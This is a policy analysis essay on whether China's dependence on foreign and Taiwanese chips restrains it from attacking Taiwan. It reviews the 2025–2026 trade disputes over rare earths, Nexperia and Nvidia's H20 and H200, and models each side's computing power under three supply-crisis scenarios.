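China wanted to control Taiwan long before the island made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* therefore argues that the chip industry discourages war but probably cannot prevent one. The chips increase the economic damage an attack would cause, but China would almost certainly attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence.

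McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, reaches a similar conclusion for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. He thinks Taiwan's chip plants are a poor prize and a poor deterrent. If losing chips can deter China, he argues, China will probably wait until it can supply itself. If China is willing to fight the United States, losing chips will not stop it, because a war would do it far more harm. The world economy would shrink by nearly 10% in a US–China war, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), and China would bear a large part of that loss.

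McCallion also worries that efforts to deter China could backfire. New American weapons take years to arrive, so announcing them could persuade Beijing to attack before they do. He would rather ease tensions and use the time to build chip plants elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see a risk that China will act before it loses its chance, but they attribute it to the move to Arizona rather than to the military balance.

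The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that China expects to fight the United States. China might attack or blockade Taiwan because it thinks the United States will stay out. It would then expect a much smaller *W*, and losing foreign supplies would make up a larger share of its total expected losses. These losses also add up, so a government might accept either the military risks of a blockade or several years without foreign chipmaking supplies, but not both.

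If, as McCallion predicts, a cautious China would wait until it could supply its own chips, then dependence restrains it in the meantime. A delay of five or ten years would matter a great deal to Taiwan. Dependence therefore seems more likely to affect when and how China acts than whether it wants to. It would probably restrain China least in a crisis over formal independence, when Beijing would think that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good.

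### Keeping China dependent on purpose

Pottinger, who was US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, wants to keep China dependent on foreign chips so that its leaders have more to fear from a war. He would let China continue buying most finished chips but restrict the machines, software and parts it needs to make its own. He calls this a "jet-engine strategy" because it targets the tools and subsystems rather than the final product. He also compares chips to oil, saying the aim is to prevent China from becoming OPEC, the group of oil exporters that can restrict supply to everyone else, rather than to cut off China's oil.

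Pottinger's proposed restrictions go well beyond AI processors. He would stop exports of equipment for making logic chips at 16–28 nm, including ASML's DUV scanners, and perhaps limit the foreign parts used in Chinese-made tools. Because controls fail when buyers can buy from another country, he proposes creating something like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which 17 countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. He accepts that such controls usually delay a rival rather than stop it.

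Pottinger does not think chips will decide whether China attacks, and writes that Beijing does not yet fear a silicon shield. But he believes Xi would order an attack only if he were optimistic that China could manage the consequences. Xi would have less reason for that optimism if China still needed foreign chips and machines.

Pham and Scholten's main objection is that each use of the supply chain as a weapon gives China a stronger reason to stop depending on it. Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly under the controls, but China was pursuing self-supply before they were imposed. The government's 2014 guidelines set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2025. It reached about 30%, by Frost & Sullivan's estimate. The controls have probably sped up China's development of chipmaking machines by pushing its factories to try domestic ones, but removing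 the controls would not end the drive for self-supply.

Copeland's theory also implies that a threat to cut off supplies deters China only if it expects to keep them as long as it leaves Taiwan alone. Under Pottinger's plan, China would lose access to the machines whatever it did, so Washington could only threaten to withhold finished chips. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington would keep allowing those sales, given how often it has changed the rules since 2022.

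No government has tried the plan as Pottinger designed it. For AI, US policy has been closer to the opposite, withholding the best processors while China could still buy older DUV scanners from ASML. The MATCH Act's ban on immersion scanners would bring policy on chipmaking machines closer to his proposal.

### How Chinese leaders and commentators describe the problem

For years, Xi has treated dependence on foreign chips as a weakness. In May 2018, a year before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, he told China's leading scientists and engineers that "key and core technologies are controlled by others" and listed high-end chips among the fields where China had to overcome its shortcomings. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal, published the speech in 2021.

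In 2020 he went further and called for China to "tighten international production chains’ dependence on China", so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. Xi evidently believes that a country can deter others by controlling what they need. He presumably thinks this works against China too, so his words lend some support to the idea that dependence restrains Beijing, though they also show that he doesn't intend to accept that restraint for long.

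Some Chinese commentators have talked about taking Taiwan's plants. In a 2021 video about the benefits of unification, Cai Jianrong said that China could nationalise TSMC immediately. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Neither speaks for the leadership, and both overlook how much the plants need from abroad. But the economist proposed seizure as a response to being cut off, which is the reaction that Copeland's theory would predict.

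### Evidence that would separate the arguments

The arguments lead to different expectations about when China puts more pressure on Taiwan.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence deters (Pham and Scholten) | China becomes bolder as it replaces foreign machines and chemicals | Pressure grows just as fast while China remains dependent |
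| Denial provokes (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick) | Pressure rises when controls tighten and eases when they loosen | Large changes in controls make no difference |
| Politics comes first (McCallion, Council on Foreign Relations) | Pressure follows elections, official visits and moves towards independence | China holds back after a serious provocation to protect its supplies |
| Deliberate dependence restrains (Pottinger) | Tight controls on machines slow self-supply and make China more cautious | Controls speed up self-supply, or China attacks while still dependent |

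The little evidence available suggests that politics explains the timing of China's military exercises better than chip controls do. China surrounded Taiwan with exercises in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The United States did not introduce its broad chip controls until two months later. Messingschlager describes another rehearsal of coercion in late 2025, around the time the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. That timing would be strange if tighter controls were the main cause of the pressure. But exercises are a much smaller commitment than a war, and leaders might ignore chip supplies when planning exercises and still worry about them when considering a war.

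Trends over several years are even harder to interpret. Since 2022 China has become stronger militarily and better at making chips, while US controls have mostly tightened. If pressure on Taiwan also rises, the increase could support any of the four arguments.

China's preparations may be more informative than its exercises. Messingschlager reports that Beijing has been preparing for sanctions, which suggests that it takes the economic costs seriously and is trying to reduce them. A sudden rise in orders for photoresist and scanner parts, well beyond what Chinese factories could use in a year, would be a more specific warning. It would still be ambiguous, because Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled when they expected new export controls, as they did with HBM and equipment in 2024.

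## What disputes since 2022 show about bargaining power

Since 2022 the United States, its allies and China have repeatedly cut each other off from chips, software or materials and then negotiated over the damage. These disputes were far milder than a war or a full embargo, but they show which shortages hurt quickly and which made a government change its policy.

At first, Chinese retaliation achieved little. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its licensing rules for DUV scanners, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted HBM, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. Neither the Netherlands nor the United States relaxed its controls in response. Retaliation had different results in 2025, when the two sides made a series of closely linked moves.

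| Date | United States and allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raise tariffs, restrict Nvidia's H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May | Halt sales of design software | Approves licences slowly |
| June–July | Restore the software, then the H20 | Speeds up licences |
| August–September | Extend US blacklist to subsidiaries; Dutch government intervenes at Nexperia | Discourages purchases of the H20 |
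| October | Threaten a further 100% tariff | Announces wider rare earth controls, blocks Nexperia's exports |
| November | Suspend the subsidiary rule and the Dutch order | Suspends the October controls, lets Nexperia's chips out |
| December | Agree to sell the H200 | Holds up most imports through 2026 |

### Magnets and design software

China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them.

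The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and officials approved applications slowly. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. The first factories stopped within two months of the rule. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. European companies also ran short of magnets, although the think tank CEPA points out that Europe had not imposed the tariffs that started the dispute.

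American and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs for 90 days, and Washington expected China to resume magnet exports. When it didn't, the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop supplying design software to China without a licence. It also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and of parts for Chinese airliners.

China imports most of its chip design software, but the halt did little damage because it lasted only about five weeks. Chinese engineers lost updates and technical support, while most of the software already on their computers kept working. A chip takes a year or more to design, so such a short halt could delay projects but would not close a factory. The halt also hurt the sellers. China provided roughly 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts.

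In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would approve magnet exports and the United States would lift its newest restrictions. China's magnet exports more than doubled that month, and Washington fully lifted the software restrictions at the start of July. Both governments regained access they had lost since April, but China kept its licensing system, which is still in force. Beijing can therefore slow the supply of magnets again without announcing a new policy.

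The dispute shows that a shortage of magnets stops factories in weeks, while a shortage of design software takes much longer to have visible effects. That gave China an advantage in a short negotiation. This does not mean China could manage without American design software, since a permanent ban would also stop licence renewals.

### The October controls and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later Beijing announced its broadest rare earth controls so far. They covered five more metals, processing equipment and some battery materials. They would also have required licences for some products made outside China with Chinese rare earths, copying the way American rules reach chips made abroad.

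The October rules were aimed partly at the chip industry. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or for the machines that make them. If Beijing had enforced this strictly, it could have threatened the supply chains of TSMC and ASML as well as those of carmakers.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. The United States halved its fentanyl-related tariff and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. China suspended the October controls and its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, and agreed to buy American soybeans.

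The truce helped end a shortage of ordinary chips from Nexperia, but its published terms did not relax American controls on advanced AI processors, HBM or chipmaking machines. Beijing had good reason to want all three, and the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were asking for easier access to HBM. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Why Do Western Governments Keep Folding to China?* is therefore only partly right to call the truce a "chips for rare earths" deal. Rare earths helped China reverse restrictions that were days or weeks old, but apparently not those Washington had maintained for years.

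Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 about five weeks after the meeting, so China may have gained more than the published terms show. But the decision also followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and McGuire says it came partly from worry that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. No one outside the negotiations can say how much rare earths contributed.

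### Nexperia and the shortage of cheap chips

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as single transistors, for cars and industrial equipment. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers in Germany and Britain, and about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

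On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, fearing that production and know-how would move to China. A Dutch court removed the chief executive a week later. ECFR's *When the chips are down* also describes American pressure on the Dutch over export controls. A new US rule on subsidiaries, published on 29 September, would have restricted Nexperia because of its owner.

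China responded within days by blocking exports of the finished chips. By the end of October, carmakers were cutting production. *How the Nexperia chip crisis upended auto supply chains* reports that Nissan and Honda made fewer cars and that the parts maker Bosch shortened working hours. Bosch bought only about €200 million of Nexperia chips a year, equal to roughly 0.2% of its own sales. Other companies make similar chips, but testing and approving a substitute can take from months to a year.

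After the truce, Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use, and in mid-November the Dutch government suspended its intervention, less than two months after acting. China had stopped a government order by threatening car production. But Wingtech did not regain control of its company, which was what it most wanted, because the court's restrictions stayed in place.

The crisis for carmakers eased, but Nexperia stayed divided. Its Dutch head office cannot use the Chinese packaging plants, and its Chinese half cannot get wafers from Europe. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese half began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and reached trial production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026. The Chinese half expects its three main product lines to be fully domestic by the end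 of the year. Although China has a great deal of capacity for ordinary chips, replacing some of the simplest ones took most of a year.

The Dutch half is making similar changes, adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In November 2026 a Dutch court allowed the officials who now oversee Nexperia to look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants.

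Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the company's two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He also says that the Dutch half has gained orders from customers who want chips that don't pass through China. A second Chinese export ban would therefore probably do less damage than the first. The Dutch half has also lost leverage, since it can no longer put much pressure on the Chinese half by withholding wafers.

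### From the H20 to the H200

The disputes over Nvidia's processors are unusual because China refused goods that its own companies wanted. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to export the H20 processor to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the Trump administration said it would allow sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that this was part of the deal over magnets.

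Beijing then discouraged purchases. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20. In the following weeks, officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200. According to McGuire, it has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the limit that normally applies to sales to China. It also contains HBM3E memory, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China separately. The United States began licensing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, and it collects its 25% fee as a tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China.

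By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Trump and Xi held a summit that month, but it did not lead to large deliveries. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

The first sizeable shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China in August. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each licensed company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia still forecast no revenue from data-centre sales to China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026).

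AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives the fullest account of how many Nvidia chips had arrived by November. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries. About 600,000 were still in Hong Kong waiting for clearance.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that tens of thousands of H200s reached Chinese customers, far fewer than the 600,000 estimated to be in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed processors of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

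On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these processors to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Why Beijing refused

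China gave up a lot of computing power by holding back these processors. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them provide 600,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026. They also contain about 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, nearly four times the number of working stacks that Chinese suppliers would have to provide in 2026 under Epoch AI's model.

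One possible explanation is that Beijing is confident in Chinese processors. Huawei's shipments have grown quickly, and officials want companies to use domestic chips for running models. But the government has made exceptions for training, where those chips are weakest. The Information reported in July that officials had offered companies limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The government would not need to do that if it thought Huawei could already replace Nvidia.

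Buyers seem even less confident. By the end of October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per processor, including its share of the server, compared with about 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT, which has half the computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

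In December 2025, McGuire offered another explanation, arguing that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better processors. He reasoned that any American chip would have helped Chinese companies, so the government was either bargaining or badly misjudging its own shortage. The offer of the H200 only months after the refusal fits his theory well.

China's next actions fit this explanation less well. If the aim was a better processor, Beijing should have accepted large numbers of H200s, or at least used them to get a visible concession. It had good opportunities at the May 2026 summit and during Xi's White House visit in September. Yet in November it was still refusing large imports, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors were still off limits. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, but each month of waiting left Chinese companies with less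 computing power than they could have had.

The refusal is also a weak threat. Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, as McGuire notes, so it can probably sell most of its production capacity to other buyers. The US government loses its 25% tariff, which would have raised about $4 billion on 600,000 processors, but that loss is unlikely to persuade Washington to give up controls it considers vital to national security.

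The evidence fits a policy of protecting Chinese suppliers better than either explanation alone. Beijing lets in some processors for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves much of the work of running models for Chinese chips. Companies put up with a shortage so that Huawei and its competitors get customers. Washington had also banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, which gave Beijing good reason to doubt that H200 supplies would last. The policy makes sense if Beijing is confident that Chinese suppliers will improve, even if it doesn't think they are good enough yet.

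### What three million H200s would add

The amount at stake was potentially much larger than 600,000 processors. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that, even in his high scenario for Huawei, the first year's imports would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

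Epoch AI's figures suggest an even larger effect. Three million H200s are equivalent to about 3 million H100s, which is 3.4 times Huawei's estimated output in 2026 and three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the H200s equally, each would get 750,000. McGuire says a data centre with that many would be almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating when he wrote, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

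He also worries about what Chinese cloud companies would do abroad. He knew of no Chinese company that owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI processors. He argues that with millions of H200s, Chinese companies could keep enough computing power at home and also sell subsidised data centres to other countries.

McGuire was warning about what the policy allowed, and actual sales were far smaller. If Nvidia delivered about 90,000 chips, that was 3% of the number he used for 2026. Beijing did more than Washington to prevent the boost to Chinese AI that he feared. His estimate still shows how much computing power China could gain if Beijing changed its policy and Nvidia resumed shipments.

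### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia argues that American companies should be allowed to compete in China. Huang reasons that programmers who learn CUDA will keep needing Nvidia's processors. If Nvidia leaves the market, he argues, Huawei will gain its revenue and users, improve faster, and then be able to sell a complete alternative to the rest of the world. Lutnick put the case more bluntly on CNBC in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and it may have been one reason they discouraged purchases.

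The argument has some support. Chinese companies shifted their 2027 budgets after the November 2026 rule on overseas rentals, which suggests that restrictions send customers to Huawei.

But this kind of dependence gives Washington less leverage than it might seem, because an H200 already in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years and no one can take it back. Suppose China needs 100 processors, has 50 and imports 20 a year. It would be 50 short if imports stopped now, but only 10 short if they stopped after two years. Needs usually grow too, so a cut-off would still hurt, but every processor sold before a crisis makes the early stages easier for China.

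Beijing also decides how dependent its companies become on foreign chips. It let in small numbers of H200s for work that Chinese processors do badly and kept out most of the rest. If it continued to do so, the imports would ease China's shortage without taking away Huawei's market. Reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software may also be weakening, since leading companies now write more of their own low-level code.

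Nvidia's case is a stronger argument about competition than about leverage. Large sales, if Beijing allowed them, would probably slow the move to Huawei's software. But China could use imported chips now and replace them later, unless Washington also restricted chipmaking machines, as Pottinger proposes.

### What happened when the truce ran out

The one-year suspension of China's October 2025 controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned in September that their return could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighters. On 9 November, Beijing extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. According to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), the extension covers certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology while China and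 the United States negotiate a broader deal.

The United States also extended its side of the truce ahead of an expected meeting between Trump and Xi (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). China later extended its separate suspension for materials such as gallium and germanium from 27 November to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

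Short extensions keep pressure on American negotiators because the threat returns every two months. They also do China less harm than restoring the controls, which would hurt its own exporters and give foreign buyers another reason to find new suppliers.

Washington tightened its rules on AI computing despite the truce. New restrictions on renting Nvidia processors abroad took effect on 19 November, ten days after the first extension. News of China's second extension came five days later. Beijing did not immediately use its most powerful threat to defend Chinese companies' access to AI processors, though it may have been saving its retaliation for the negotiations.

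Chipmaking machines could become the next test of bargaining power. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their rules on immersion DUV scanners with Washington's, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they refused, Washington could apply its own restrictions to their machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

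The bill's supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defence budget. But in early December 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch government has promised to do everything it can to stop the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner has said that allies should agree on export restrictions together. For now, Dutch and Japanese licensing rules remain looser than Washington wants.

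ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company earns about 20% of its revenue in China, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, its argument about dependence is better than Nvidia's, because governments can withhold a scanner's spare parts and servicing long after the sale.

### Where China's leverage came from

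In these cases, China's leverage came almost entirely from goods that others could not replace in time. Carmakers would still have run out of magnets and Nexperia's transistors if Huawei had made no AI processors in 2025, and doubling Huawei's output would not have stopped any more foreign factories. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, likewise concludes that China's leverage comes from basic supply chains and not from "frontier technologies".

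Bargaining power in these disputes depended much less on the value of the goods than on how quickly buyers ran out and how long a replacement took. That also explains why the software halt put less pressure on China than the magnet shortage put on the United States, even though China depends heavily on American design tools. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a US congressional commission, warns that this kind of leverage can last for years where new suppliers take a long time to build up. But using it gives customers a reason to leave, and both halves of Nexperia have already started to replace each other.

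Shortages of magnets and cheap chips helped China get some new restrictions reversed and others delayed. They did not get it Blackwell processors, EUV machines or unrestricted access to HBM, and they did not prevent the new rule on overseas rentals.

Chinese AI processors had a smaller, indirect effect. They made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H20 and H200, although refusing them hurt Chinese companies badly. The Trump administration also offered the H200 partly because some officials thought Huawei was catching up. If McGuire is right that Huawei was not catching up, China benefited because officials overestimated its production. That would help China little in a real cut-off, when it would have to rely on what its factories could make.

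## What each side would lose in three supply crises

Because installed processors keep running during a cut-off, the harm to a country depends on how many it already has, how quickly they wear out and how many new ones it can still get. A simple formula combines the three:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀(1 − *d*)ᵗ + *F* × *t*

*K*₀ is the computing power a country has when the crisis begins, and *K*(*t*) is what it has *t* years later. *d* is the share of the original stock that fails or becomes too old to run each year, and *F* is the new supply per year. The formula leaves out failures among the new processors, so it slightly overstates *K*(*t*) in a long crisis.

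The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the crisis begins in January 2027 and that 10% of the original stock is lost each year. That rate is a guess, because cloud companies don't publish their loss rates and ChinaTalk makes no deduction for burnt-out processors. Most installed processors are fairly new, though. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

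### How much computing power each country has

Pham and Scholten give the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%. The Federal Reserve (2025) also gives the United States 74%, with 14% for China and 4.8% for the EU. Its figures are based on a count of known AI supercomputers up to July 2025, which covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, a similar count, put China at 15% in May 2025.

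Newer estimates cover far more hardware but measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts the processors Chinese companies own, while its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where processors ended up. ChinaTalk counts all the hardware Chinese companies can use.

| Estimate | Date | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
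| Federal Reserve | July 2025 | 74% | 14% | Known AI supercomputers |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Not given | Just over 5% | Processors that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | Not given | 14% | Processors in China, including smuggled ones, and those rented abroad |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Where processors sold since 2022 ended up |

China's share ranges from 5% to 14%, mostly because of smuggling and overseas rentals. In a crisis, the processors' location matters most, because a government can seize or protect those on its own territory.

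The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia's output adds 23 million during the year. Google's processors probably add about 6 million, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments at 2 million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. Chinese designers add about a million, which brings the total at the end of 2026 to roughly 45 million. If 72% of those are in the United States, American data centres hold about 32 million.

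ChinaTalk's figures imply that 1.8 million were inside China in spring 2026. Adding the year's output from Chinese designers and a few imports gives about 3 million. The true number could be higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 450,000, and Epoch's estimate of a 10% share would put China's total at 4.5 million.

The American stock is also growing much faster. If 72% of Nvidia's and Google's output goes to the United States, the stock there grows by about 21 million a year, seven times the total inside China. American companies have much larger individual data centres too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

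### Crisis one: the United States and its allies cut China off

In this crisis, China would lose access to foreign processors, HBM, chipmaking machines and servicing. In spring 2026 Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, which foreign governments could order the owners to switch off. If the companies still rent that much, they would lose a quarter of their total of 4 million in a day.

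After that, the damage would depend on how much Huawei's factories could produce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents with foreign memory, 495,000 with only Chinese memory (mostly 950PRs, which have slower memory), and at most 120,000 with only Chinese HBM.

China would need about 300,000 new AI processors a year to replace the tenth of its 3 million that fails. Huawei could make that many without foreign memory, but only by relying on the 950PR. China's ability to generate text quickly would then decline more than its total number of processors, because the failing Nvidia processors have much faster memory than their replacements.

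The table shows how much computing power China would have, in millions of H100-equivalents, starting from 3 million. The third row assumes that Huawei's output halves each year after the first, as scanners drift out of alignment and spare parts run out.

| Huawei's output | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 880,000 a year, no cut-off | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 495,000 a year, no foreign memory | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
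| 495,000 in the first year, then halving | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Stops at once | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

After three months, the four cases differ little. Even if its factories decayed for three years, China would have about as much computing power as when the crisis began. The cut-off would therefore stop China's computing power from growing, but the only existing services it would shut down are those that run on rented hardware.

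The halving is a guess, and the real decline could be much slower. Chinese chipmakers already replace worn parts with parts from other machines, according to an industry executive quoted in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Suppose 10 of a factory's 100 machines break down each year, each in a different part, and one scrapped machine can repair four others. The factory would scrap two of the ten each year and use their parts to repair the other eight. But this fails when the same part wears out in every machine, as a scanner's laser does, because the scrapped machines' copies of that part are worn out too.

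A cut-off would also make it hard for Huawei to make the 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in 2028, because CXMT still buys many of its machines abroad. China would lose future imports too. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have more computing power than all the chips Huawei could make in a year without foreign memory.

Meanwhile, the American stock would grow from 32 million to about 86 million in three years, even if yearly supply stayed at its 2026 level. China's computing power would fall from 9% of America's to less than 4%. Whether Beijing would make concessions to avoid falling further behind depends on how much it values keeping up in frontier AI, since its military could run a large model on a tiny part of China's existing stock.

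The United States would lose very little computing power. Nvidia already sells little in China and can find other buyers, so the main harm would come from lost sales for toolmakers such as ASML and any retaliation by Beijing.

### Crisis two: Taiwan's plants stop

A war or blockade would reverse the pattern, since American companies depend on Taiwan for nearly all their new processors. As of January 2026, 94% of US imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy. Huawei could then become the world's largest maker of AI processors at its current output.

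Huawei would produce more computing power than its competitors only if almost none of their output survived. The table shows the surviving share at which the two sides would produce equal amounts.

| Huawei's yearly output | Share of Nvidia's output | Share of Nvidia's and Google's output |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000, with foreign memory | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 495,000, with Chinese memory only | 2.2% | 1.7% |
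| 120,000, with Chinese HBM only | 0.5% | 0.4% |

#### What plants outside Taiwan could make

TSMC's plant in Arizona began making 4 nm chips in early 2025, including dies for Nvidia's processors, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. When TSMC announced the plant in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Only a small part of that would be enough to match Huawei:

1. A Blackwell processor counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so matching Huawei's 880,000 would take 352,000 Blackwells a year.
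2. Each Blackwell has two dies of about 800 mm². A wafer has room for about 64 of them. If 70% work, one wafer provides enough dies for 22 processors.
3. Nvidia would need 16,000 wafers a year, or about 1,300 a month. That is 7% of the plant's planned capacity.

If Nvidia got a quarter of the capacity, it could make 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly four times Huawei's output in 2026. Apple and other customers would compete for the wafers, but Washington could give AI processors priority.

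Packaging is a bigger problem than dies. As of August 2025, TSMC still had to send its Arizona dies to Taiwan for packaging, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. To match Huawei, Nvidia would need to have about 29,000 Blackwells a month packaged somewhere else. Intel, Samsung and the packaging company Amkor do similar work outside Taiwan, but a line set up for one design needs new tooling and testing before it can handle another. So Nvidia might ship very few new processors in the first months, even with dies piling up in Arizona.

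Samsung and Intel could also print dies, but they would take longer to help. The OECD counts 0.84 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month of advanced logic capacity in the United States, more than half as much as in Taiwan. Intel owns much of the US capacity. South Korea, where Samsung has most of its plants, has less than China's 0.39 million. But Nvidia designed its processors for TSMC's design rules. To use another foundry, its engineers would have to lay out the circuits again, check them and wait for test chips, which would probably take more than a year. These plants could therefore help very little in the first year of a crisis, though they could matter a lot by the third.

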